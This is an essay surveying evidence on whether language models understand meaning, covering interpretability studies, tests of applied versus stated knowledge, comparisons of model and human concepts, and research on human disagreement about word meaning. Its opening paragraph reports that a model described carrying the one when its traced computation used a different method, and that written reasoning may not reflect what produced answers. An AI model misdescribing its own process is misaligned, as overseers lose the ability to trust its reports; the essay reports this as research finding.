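The simplest way to find out how a model reached an answer is to ask it, but models can describe methods they haven't used. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum at about 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described carrying the one. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may not show what produced the answer, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes the view that much of it can be removed without loss.

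Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability therefore study the numbers inside the network. Beckmann and Queloz use results from this field to argue that language models can have three kinds of understanding: of concepts, of the state of the world and of principles. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, so in each case they look for something inside the model that unites many separate pieces of information.

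A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers in which many ideas overlap. To separate them, researchers train a second network to rebuild that activity from a few "features" chosen from a much longer list. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for one such concept, the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. To test whether the feature affected the model's answers, the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and mentioned its beautiful orange colour.

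This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only matches strings of letters, because a photograph and a French description have no letters in common. It is weaker evidence of how much information about bridges the model contains. Researchers also disagree about how reliably the second network finds features that the model uses.

The evidence about states of the world comes from Othello, a board game in which players trap each other's discs and flip them to their own colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves. They left out every game that began with one of the possible opening moves, about a quarter of all games. The model still made legal moves when tested on those games, which it could hardly have memorized.

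Li and colleagues then trained small classifiers to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the best were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that the model stored the board in a simpler form than these results suggested, marking discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A classifier might pick up information that the model never uses, so both teams altered the internal record of the board, for example by flipping one disc. The model then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it used the record. Towards the end of a game, however, the model seemed to rely on the record less, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then.

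Beckmann and Queloz take their example of principles from arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network on sums that wrap around at 113, much as hours wrap around at 12. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorized its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the other sums right. The training penalized large internal numbers, which favours a compact method over a long memorized list.

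The researchers worked out what the method was. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle, so that a becomes the angle 2πka/113, where k sets how fast the circle turns. It adds two angles x and y with the formula taught in schools,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

together with the matching formula for sines. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

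The right answer always scores 1, because a + b − c is then 0 or a whole turn. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to the score for 13 to tell them apart reliably, but 14 scores only −0.61 with k = 40. The network adds the scores from five values of k, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

The network's method isn't a trick by any reasonable standard, because it works on sums the network has never seen for the same reason that it works on the ones it has seen. The network can only do modular arithmetic, so a system doesn't need general intelligence to learn a principle. But the network doesn't use language, and modular arithmetic is much tidier than the meaning of a word like "pen".

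Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku tested something closer to ordinary reading. The researchers asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model had therefore not simply learned that "Austin" tends to follow "Dallas" and "capital". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with Californian ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and other features determined the language of the reply.

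In the Dallas example, the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these cases may be clearer than most.

Beckmann and Queloz think mixtures like this are normal in language models, and that bad methods sometimes override good ones. Researchers have found a mechanism that checks whether an argument is logically valid regardless of its subject. But a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit, because other mechanisms respond to the implausible content. In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues suppressed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite texts and answer factual questions from memory, but it could still reason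 logically and answer questions about a passage it was given. This result would be surprising if the model's reasoning were only recitation.

People also use shortcuts and judge arguments partly by whether they like the conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice and override these habits, and that people look for simple principles that explain many facts. They conclude that models have some understanding, but that good test results are a weaker reason to trust a model than to trust a person.

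Most of this evidence comes from toy networks and from models released by 2024. Some researchers have since repeated the Othello work with larger models, and in 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues found internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest models probably contain similar structures because they were developed from the same methods, but nobody has shown how many of their answers depend on these structures.

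### Right definitions and wrong uses

Much of the case against machine understanding comes from models that explain a concept correctly and then misuse it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin by asking why exams work. A teacher can reasonably infer from a few correct answers that a student understands the whole subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes.

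Let f* be the correct way of sorting examples into those that fit a concept and those that don't, and let F be the set of all the ways people sort them. Mancoridis and colleagues call a small set of questions a keystone if anyone who sorts in one of the ways in F and answers every question correctly must be using f*. A model whose way of sorting is outside F can answer the keystone questions correctly without using f*. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

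The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to identify, produce and edit examples of the concepts. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained how an ABAB rhyme scheme works, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers about concepts that a model had defined correctly.

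| Model | Classifying examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven models | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates for classifying in their published figures. A program that guessed would get half of those questions wrong, and the doubling makes its error rate 100 per cent.

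*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes the results look worse than they are. The post also halves the figures for producing and editing, although those had not been doubled. Its better objection is that the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. Students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition isn't much of a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that many of the models' mistakes are ones that nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone that required some correct uses as well as a definition, and models that passed it did only slightly better on further questions. The LessWrong writer still doubted that people would do as badly as the models.

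Some of the mistakes may occur because a model receives words as numbered fragments rather than as sounds or letters. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common system splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Counting syllables or recognizing a rhyme from those numbers is hard. A deaf reader might have similar trouble with rhyme and still understand poems very well. But the way words are split can't explain mistakes about game theory.

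Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models' answers were consistent. They asked a model for an example of a concept, or for something that wasn't one, and then asked it separately whether its answer fitted the concept. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent 32 per cent of the time, but the rate was only 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, which were both trained to reason at length before answering. Yet consistent answers can still be wrong. The table shows that DeepSeek-R1 was no better than GPT-4o at producing examples and was worse at editing them.

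In another test, models wrote and answered their own questions on subjects they had just got right, and then marked the answers. After allowing for guessing in the published figures, the marking was wrong or exposed a wrong answer about 31 per cent of the time. In one case, Claude correctly said that two people were third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer as a mistake. Many people who know what a cousin is would also hesitate over this case.

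Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on the leading models of 2026, which are much more capable, but related gaps still appeared in work from that year. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses stories in which a character lacks a piece of information. In a typical one, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. A model may correctly say that she doesn't know about the mould and then predict that she will complain about it instead of paying. On these stories, models scored 21 to 72 percentage points lower on predicting or judging what characters did than on saying what they knew. A Llama model was right about what characters knew 99.4 per cent of the time but about their actions only 27.5 per cent of the time.

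The gap was much smaller on another set of stories, at most 8.5 points, and on a third set a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. The researchers also recovered part of the lost accuracy, for instance by getting models to reason step by step. A model that answers correctly after a little prompting had at least some of the necessary knowledge and failed to use it. *CORE* (2025) describes something similar in mathematics, where models that got an exercise wrong could usually still recite the relevant concept accurately. But that check covered only failures, so it can't show how common the problem is, and some mathematics students do the same.

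A plausible explanation is that textbooks repeat a definition in nearly the same words, which makes it easy to memorize, while uses of the concept vary widely. If so, reciting the definition is a shortcut that answers "what is a haiku?" but doesn't help a model write one. That would make the definitions a trick in the strict sense, but not the correct uses, and even the models of 2024 used these concepts correctly more often than not.

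### Whether models' concepts resemble people's

A model might use a word correctly and still attach a different concept to it than people do. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested for such differences in 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a task that psychologists had already given to people. Each model had to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Someone who hears "art" might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

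The researchers sorted the answers into sensations and movements, feelings and inner states, social matters, and associations between words. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less. The researchers then checked whether, for example, the nouns that led people to mention feelings also led models to mention them. They measured this with a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while the researchers estimated that the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. A second experiment, with 235 abstract words from a different study, gave 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people.

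The human figures compare group averages, so one person would presumably agree with the group less than 0.97 suggests. But the gap is too large for this to explain much of it, and the models resembled one another far more than they resembled people.

The result changed when the researchers asked models directly to rate how strongly 751 nouns related to such things as colour, emotion and morality. The best correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, against about 0.87 between people, and larger models did better. So the models could largely identify which words go with feelings, although they didn't mention feelings when they answered freely. A chatbot that responds to "grief" with "mourning" instead of a tight throat hasn't made a mistake, but a person would be less likely to give that answer first. This difference lasted into the models of 2026. It is evidence that models and people organize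 concepts differently, but not that the models' successes are tricks.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the word vectors inside more than 40 models with classic experiments on how people sort 1,049 things into 34 categories. The vectors formed groups much like people's, but they were worse at capturing typicality, such as people's view that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. For most models, the correlation with people's typicality judgments was below 0.2.

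The ranking of the models makes this hard to interpret. The small model BERT did best on typicality among those reported, at 0.38, and simple word vectors from the early 2010s did better than the networks behind most modern chatbots. Those vectors can't follow a conversation, so if they did better than models that can, the comparison probably doesn't measure what people care about when they ask whether a machine understands. Shani and colleagues also couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, because their internal vectors aren't public.

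Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, measured the brain's magnetic fields in a speaker telling eight stories in Mandarin and in 22 people listening to the recording. Other people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten scales. Both sets of ratings helped to explain how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's. The larger models came closer to people, but they still differed most on emotion, social content and whether something is alive. The newest model was GPT-4.1, so the gap may have narrowed since. Still, the differences were largest where someone who thinks that experience matters would expect them.

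### The AI effect

Weizenbaum remarked in 1966 that a program loses its magic once somebody explains it. The observer then sees a collection of simple procedures and thinks he could have written it himself. In a related habit, known as the AI effect, people treat a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine can do it, and then say that the machine's way of doing it doesn't count. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this habit in 1979 as a regular part of the field's history.

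Chess is the best-known case. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought any program that could beat everyone would have to be generally intelligent. This is step 2 of the argument with chess in place of language. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions a second. Many people decided that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed.

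That decision was reasonable, because they had learned something about chess. They knew how Deep Blue worked and could see that it had none of the other abilities Hofstadter had expected. Changing one's mind in this way is not moving the goalposts, provided the critic also gives up the old claim that the task requires general intelligence.

The complaint about the AI effect is fair when only the machine's success has changed. Someone who said in 2015 that resolving a pronoun required common sense, and who now calls it pattern-matching without saying what the pattern is, has given no reason for the change. The complaint is also fair against people whose only objection is that a model multiplies numbers. Any explanation of how a system understands would have to mention parts that don't understand, and a description of neurons sounds no more intelligent than a description of multiplication.

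The complaint is unfair to critics who find a shortcut and show where it fails, as Gururangan and McCoy did, or who raise their doubts before the machine succeeds, as Hofstadter did about the Winograd schemas. Bar-Hillel did both in 1960 with his pair of sentences about the inkstand. Someone who calls a current model's translations a trick should also be able to name the shortcut and give sentences where it fails.

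## How far people agree about meaning

Step 4 of the argument is that people do not agree on what words mean, so engineers have no fixed table of meanings to build into a machine. People who worked on search and the Semantic Web had reason to think so, because they had watched customers and colleagues try to write such tables. One example is the Canadian lawyers who never finished their list of search topics. But a few stories can't show how much people disagree, or what their disagreement implies for machines.

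### Catalogues and points of view

Shirky thought that a single ontology for everyone would fail because any system for labelling information "describes a worldview". Soviet librarians made the classics of Marxism-Leninism the first category in their catalogue. Melvil Dewey, whose system many libraries still use, put all books on non-Christian religions into one category, the last in his religion section. Nobody can convert one of these catalogues neatly into the other, because their makers disagreed about what matters. Shirky expected the same trouble in science. Biologists were still arguing about what a gene is, so they had several competing standards for describing genetic information, and no committee could impose a single standard until biologists agreed.

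He also gave an example about the company Nike. US citizens are people, the First Amendment covers the rights of US citizens, and Nike has First Amendment protection, so a program could conclude that Nike is a person. That is correct in free speech law, because courts treat corporations as people. But if the program combined this conclusion with a medical database, it could infer that Nike has kidneys.

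Lawyers and doctors use "person" in two different senses, but they agree on the facts about Nike. They all know that it has legal rights and no body. An ontology can list the two senses separately once somebody notices the difference.

In *Metacrap*, Cory Doctorow (2001) imagined washing machine makers trying to agree on a common scheme for describing their products. A company selling small, environmentally friendly machines would put energy and water consumption at the top, while one selling flashy machines would start with colour. Doctorow concluded that nobody can draw up a neutral scheme, and that reasonable people can disagree forever about how to describe something. He gave the example of a person who insists that he is studying cultural anthropology, not watching cartoons.

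Yet both manufacturers know what energy consumption is, and either could fill in the other's form. They disagree about which facts should impress the buyer. Several other obstacles on Doctorow's list have little to do with meaning, such as lying, laziness and bad spelling. For example, he searched eBay for "plam" and found nine listings for "Plam Pilots". He still thought descriptive labels were useful for rough guesses, but he put more trust in evidence that people leave without trying to describe anything, such as the links between web pages that Google counts.

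Of these examples, only the gene example is clearly a dispute about what a word means. Finding out how common such disputes are requires counting them.

### Measuring agreement

The usual method is to have several people label the same texts independently and see how often they give the same label. Raw agreement can be misleading, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Suppose that two people sort 100 sentences containing "pen" into those about writing tools and those about enclosures, and that they agree on 80. If each of them uses each label half the time, chance alone would make them agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, or half the sentences. The standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

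κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

The correction can make a large difference. If both people had chosen "writing tool" for 90 of the 100 sentences, the agreement expected by chance would have been 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent, and the same 80 per cent agreement would give a kappa of −0.11. The low score would be fair, because with those totals they could not both have chosen "enclosure" for any sentence.

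Philippov and colleagues also measured how far their three lexicographers agreed on the 363 doubtful cases from their word-sense test. Each lexicographer had separately chosen senses from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary that divides meanings very finely. The words had between 2 and 49 senses each. The researchers then merged senses that are practically the same, using groups they had made for a learners' dictionary, and measured agreement on the same choices again. The table uses a version of kappa for three or more people.

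| | WordNet's fine senses | Merged senses |
|---|---|---|
| All three lexicographers agree | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Two given lexicographers agree | 47–59% | 69–79% |
| Kappa for all three | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Professional lexicographers given the same sentence and the same list of WordNet senses all chose the same sense only about a third of the time. In a sentence reporting no evidence that a jury was driven by passion, two chose the everyday sense of "evidence", and the third chose the legal sense because the sentence was about a court ruling. In another sentence a scientist "says" something, and they disagreed about whether this meant speaking aloud, since the quotation might have come from his writing. In both cases they took the same message from the sentence and disagreed only about which sense to assign to a word, which makes the low agreement less alarming.

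Merging senses also makes agreement easier simply because it leaves fewer options. Brown, Rood and Palmer had asked whether annotators disagree because they have too many senses to choose from or because the distinctions are too subtle. Philippov and colleagues merged senses at random 1,000 times, into groups of the same sizes as those they had formed by meaning. Random merging raised kappa by 0.09 on average and merging by meaning raised it by 0.20, so a good part of the disagreement came from subtle distinctions.

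These words were also unusually hard, because the lexicographers reviewed only doubtful cases. In an earlier study that they cite, an expert scored about 91 per cent on a random sample of 400 words from the same test. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably right, because the test still had the mistaken labels that the lexicographers later corrected. People evidently agree on the senses of most words in ordinary text.

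People draw conclusions from what they read far more often than they choose word senses from a dictionary's list. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) measured how much people agree about such conclusions. The researchers showed 500 pairs of sentences from five existing collections to 50 online workers per pair. The workers had to assume that the first sentence was true and rate the second on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After the researchers discarded unreliable workers and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

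The researchers wanted to know whether the disagreements were just noise. If each pair has one correct answer and people miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single hump around that answer, wide for a hard pair and narrow for an easy one. If people interpret the sentences differently, the ratings may form two or more humps. For example, some readers will take "Some of the guests left early" as a hint that others stayed, and rate it very likely that not everyone left early. Others will go strictly by the words and put the slider in the middle, so the average rating would represent neither group.

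The researchers set aside ten ratings for each pair. They fitted two curves to the rest, one with a single hump and one that could have several, then checked which predicted the ten ratings better. For most pairs, extra humps made no difference. Where they did, they nearly always improved the predictions, so the same split would probably appear among new people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that many disagreements persisted when they collected more ratings or changed the amount of context. Researchers call stable differences like these human label variation, to distinguish them from mistakes. These differences are good evidence for step 4, although they affect a minority of sentences.

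### Whether people share concepts

People might agree about most sentences and still have different ideas behind the words. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for such differences in 1,799 Americans recruited online. Each participant got the name of one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. Someone given "finch" answered 36 questions, one for each pair of the other nine animals, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants answered each question twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer.

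Marti and colleagues conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree about a typical question. Agreement between participants averaged only 50 per cent, and ranged from 33 to 62 per cent depending on the word. Participants repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time, so they were not choosing at random.

These figures are hard to reconcile with questions that have only two answers. If 90 people split evenly, two picked at random will agree about half the time, and any uneven split produces more agreement. A split of 70 to 30, for instance, gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent. So average agreement can't fall to 33 per cent. An overall average of 50 per cent would mean that people split almost evenly on nearly every question, presumably including whether a robin or a whale is more like a finch. The figure probably measures something other than the plain share of matching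 answers, such as agreement corrected for chance, and people may agree more than it suggests.

The main analysis, which doesn't depend on that figure, sorts people into groups whose members answer alike, without fixing the number of groups in advance. A single group would leave many answers unexplained, but putting each person in a separate group would explain every answer without revealing anything. The method therefore starts by favoring a few large groups. If nine people are already in groups of six and three, a tenth person starts with a 6 in 10 chance of belonging to the larger group, a 3 in 10 chance of belonging to the smaller one and a 1 in 10 chance of starting her own. Her answers then change these odds. The method also allows for inconsistency by assuming that two members of a group give matching answers about as often as one person repeats her own.

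The researchers found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Using a formula from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed, they calculated that the whole population might have as many as 50 groups for some words.

The sizes of the groups matter more than their number. If 60 per cent of people belong to one group, 30 per cent to another and 10 per cent to a third, the probability that two people belong to the same group is

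0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

Marti and colleagues estimated this probability at 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians. By this measure, two Americans who talk about Abraham Lincoln or Joe Biden probably have different concepts of him.

The participants had little idea how many people agreed with them. They generally expected about two-thirds to do so, whatever the true figure was, and gave higher estimates only for questions on which agreement was above about 80 per cent. Even when almost nobody shared their answer, most of them thought they were in the majority.

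In this study, a "concept" is a pattern of answers about similarity, which is only part of what people usually mean by knowing a word's meaning. Someone who thinks of swimming may say that a penguin is more like a whale than a chicken, and someone who thinks of birds may say the opposite, but both would identify the same animals as penguins. In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians. The researchers again found several groups for each word, but nearly everyone agreed on many of the questions. Most people said that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that this disagreement might be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

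People's own definitions also overlap a good deal. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to define nine everyday words, including "plant", "jacket" and "chess", in 100 to 150 characters. They converted the definitions to vectors and measured how similar people's definitions of the same word were, with identical vectors scoring 1. The average ranged from 0.79 for "plant" to 0.85 for "jacket". The agreement is weaker than these scores suggest, because even a definition of a rose and a definition of a jacket score about 0.67.

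The researchers also used the definitions to predict which of two examples each person would find more typical, such as a tall oak or a small potted orchid for "plant". Their predictions were right 63 per cent of the time using the person's own definition and 60.6 per cent using another participant's, so most of the useful information in a person's definition was also in someone else's.

Durstewitz and Buehler put more weight on the finding that some people's definitions were far from everybody else's, which accounted for 65 to 73 per cent of the variation in the distances between people. They connect this with the idea that each person has a stable private version of a concept. But the participants defined each word only once, and a clumsily written definition would also be far from the others.

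Two people with the same concepts of blue and green may still give different names to a colour halfway between them. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate disagreement over such borderline cases from disagreement that comes from having different concepts. They used cartoon faces with eight adjustable features, such as the shape of the mouth and eyebrows. In one experiment, 253 people took turns adjusting one feature at a time to make a face as happy, sad or ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated 1,028 of the faces for six emotions.

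People disagreed even about clearly happy faces, so borderline cases were not the only cause of disagreement. They disagreed most about whether an emotion was positive or negative when the face was ambiguous, but their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. They agreed more about labels that obviously didn't fit. For the happy faces, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread, was 0.59 for happiness and 0.46 for sadness.

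The researchers had adjusted for differences in how people use a slider, so the result probably isn't just due to some people preferring extreme ratings. The disagreement is still mostly about degree. Two people who differ about how happy a broad smile looks will both call the face happy, and that is usually enough for conversation.

### How people understand one another anyway

Philosophers have debated a more extreme version of this problem. On some theories, including Rapaport's, what a word means to someone depends on its connections to all that person's other words and beliefs. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so it seems to follow that no two people ever mean the same thing by what they say. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore considered this conclusion outlandish and counted it against such theories.

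Rapaport (2002), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, accepts the conclusion and denies that it is outlandish. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought communication would be impossible if people meant the same things by their words. Someone who has walked along Piccadilly attaches more meaning to the name than someone who knows only that it is an important street in London. If a word could have only one exact meaning, travellers couldn't tell people at home what they had seen.

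According to Rapaport, people almost never understand one another perfectly but nearly always come close. They ignore small misunderstandings and negotiate about the rest. A listener guesses what the speaker means, tests the guess by asking a question or by making a remark and noting the response, and revises it if necessary. Rapaport recalls a lecture on endangered species that he heard as a graduate student. He and his friends thought the speaker had invented an animal called the "blue wile" for a thought experiment. A question would have cleared this up, but they realized only after the talk that he was an Australian talking about the blue whale.

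Fodor and Lepore could object that people can negotiate meaning only if they already share some meanings. A listener who asks "By 'wile', do you mean the animal?" needs the speaker to understand "mean" and "animal" as she does. Rapaport can answer that the two meanings need only be close enough for the conversation to continue, but then people's meanings must be fairly close from the start. Nearly everyone agreed on some of the questions about seals, which suggests that they are.

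In *Shades of confusion*, Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) observed something like negotiation in a two-player game. Both players saw the same four words, and one had to convey one of the words by sending only a colour. Nearly everyone would choose the same colour for some words, such as "lemon", but people choose many different colours for others, such as "fairness". After each guess, the sender saw what the partner had chosen and the partner saw the right answer. Each pair played six rounds with the same words, and random guesses would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

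| Words in the game | Correct in the first round | Correct in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| People mostly choose the same colour | 67% | 91% |
| People choose many different colours | 54% | 78% |

By the last round, pairs did better with words that had no obvious colour than they had done at first with the easier words. They had no table matching words to colours, so they worked out their own matches as they played. The game gave them quick and reliable feedback, which ordinary conversation often doesn't.

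Murthy and colleagues also found that people knew when others were likely to choose the same colour for a word. In a separate experiment, 485 people chose a colour for each word and rated how strongly they expected others to make the same choice. Averaged by word, their expectations correlated at 0.88 with actual agreement. This seems to contradict what Marti and colleagues found, but it is much easier to see that "fairness" has a less obvious colour than "lemon" than to tell which questions about finches will divide people. The high correlation also shows only that people ranked the words roughly correctly, which they could do while overestimating agreement about all of them.

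People can communicate successfully without meaning the same thing. Rapaport retells a story about the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists discussing a problem about a molecule. He thought they were talking about lattice theory, a branch of mathematics, and answered in those terms. They understood his answer as chemistry, and it solved their problem.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that something similar could be true of a whole language. Two translators could write manuals that both fitted everything the speakers said and did but translated their sentences differently, and no further fact would make one manual correct. Liu and colleagues borrow his comparison with bushes clipped to the same outward shape whose branches grow differently inside. If Quine was right, step 4 is true in a very strong sense, because even a single speaker's words have no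 uniquely correct table of meanings. But then a machine that used words just as people do would miss nothing about their meaning, because there would be nothing more to get right, and Searle would reject that conclusion.

### Whether disagreement supports the argument

The evidence counts against a single, detailed, hand-built ontology for everyone. Even lexicographers disagree about fine distinctions between word senses, and merging similar senses improves their agreement. This fits the trade-off Shirky described, in which larger groups can agree about less.

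Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, thought some critics of the Semantic Web took this too far. In *The Semantic Web: Apotheosis of Annotation, but What Are Its Semantics?* (2008), he replied to the popular complaint that people in a field find it hard to agree on an ontology. He wrote that if this were a good objection, nobody could formalize science or medicine, with or without the Semantic Web, and that the whole history of science suggests otherwise. His example of the complaint was a 2007 blog post, not Shirky's essay.

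An example from biology supports Wilks here. In the late 1990s biologists began the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what gene products do and where in the cell they do it. They could agree on much of this without first agreeing on what a gene is. The reply is weaker against Shirky's main claim, which was about a single ontology for everything. Scientists formalize one field at a time, and people in each field spend years learning to use its words the same way.

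Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of search research, raised an objection that Wilks took more seriously. She quoted an entry from an auction catalogue, "A Charles II parcel-gilt cagework cup, circa 1670", and asked what a formal description could preserve beyond the fact that it is a cup. She seems to have thought that technical ontologies might work in a specialized field such as medicine, but not for language in general. Wilks answered that dictionaries, translations and summaries routinely express the same content in other words. He agreed that the terms in an ontology are still words, with the ambiguity of words. He wanted programs to derive ontologies from large collections of text. Such ontologies could follow changes in usage and wouldn't depend on a committee.

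Even if no fixed table is possible, that doesn't show that a machine needs general intelligence. The Canadian lawyers had general intelligence and still didn't finish their list, and a machine as intelligent as they were would have had the same difficulty. A less general machine might also manage without a table, by learning from examples how different people use a word, as language models do.

Step 4 also conflicts with the best evidence for step 1, the claim that understanding what people mean takes open-ended knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen is a problem for machines only because competent readers who know the story all choose the playpen. If half of them had pictured a fountain pen, a program that did the same would not have been wrong. The Winograd schemas likewise made a useful test because people nearly always agreed on the answers. When people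 disagree widely about what something means, critics have no standard for showing that a machine has misunderstood it.

A defender of the argument could say that people agree about clear cases and disagree about fine distinctions. Most of the studies fit that description, but it weakens step 4, because engineers could in principle write down the meanings people agree on, and where people disagree, a machine would only have to give an answer within the range of theirs.

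The defender can use negotiation to improve step 4. If people work out what their words mean during a conversation, a listener has to notice when a guess has gone wrong, think of what else the speaker might have meant and ask a sensible question. No table can do this, however long, but a narrow program can do a little of it, as Weizenbaum's did when it asked about the ball. Doing the same for anything people might talk about would take the wide knowledge that step 1 describes. This version of step 4 therefore supports step 1, but it gives no reason to believe step 2, which says that only a general intelligence could have that knowledge.

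## Whether machines fall within the range of human disagreement

When people disagree about what a text means, no machine can match all of them. "Human-level" could then mean that a machine agrees with people as often as they agree with one another, that it predicts how a group of readers will divide, or that it resolves differences in meaning by talking, as people do when they notice them. A machine could meet one of these standards and fail the others, and each bears on step 4 differently.

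### Agreeing as often as people do

Political scientists often sort thousands of texts with a codebook, a set of rules for applying labels. They usually treat people's labels as correct and count a program's departures from them as errors. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did not make that assumption in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 14 published studies, chose one yes-or-no question from each, such as whether a text was an example of negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts at random per study. The three, all doctoral students, labelled every text without discussing the hard ones. Thirteen language models, released between May 2024 (Mistral 7B) and April 2026 (GPT-5.5), labelled the same texts using the same codebooks.

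Across the 14 studies, the coders' agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. Alpha corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does.

To find out whether models make mistakes on the texts that people disagree about, the researchers set aside one of the three coders. If the other two gave a text the same label, the researchers counted it as clear, and otherwise as ambiguous. They measured how often each model agreed with the coder they had set aside, then repeated the process with each of the other coders set aside and averaged the results.

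| | Seven studies with more agreement | Seven studies with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coders with one another (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with coders (alpha, without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models with the held-out coder, clear texts | 89% | 81% |
| Models with the held-out coder, ambiguous texts | 66% | 65% |
| Chance that two models differ, coders unanimous | 7.5% | 8.5% |
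| Chance that two models differ, coders split | 25% | 24% |

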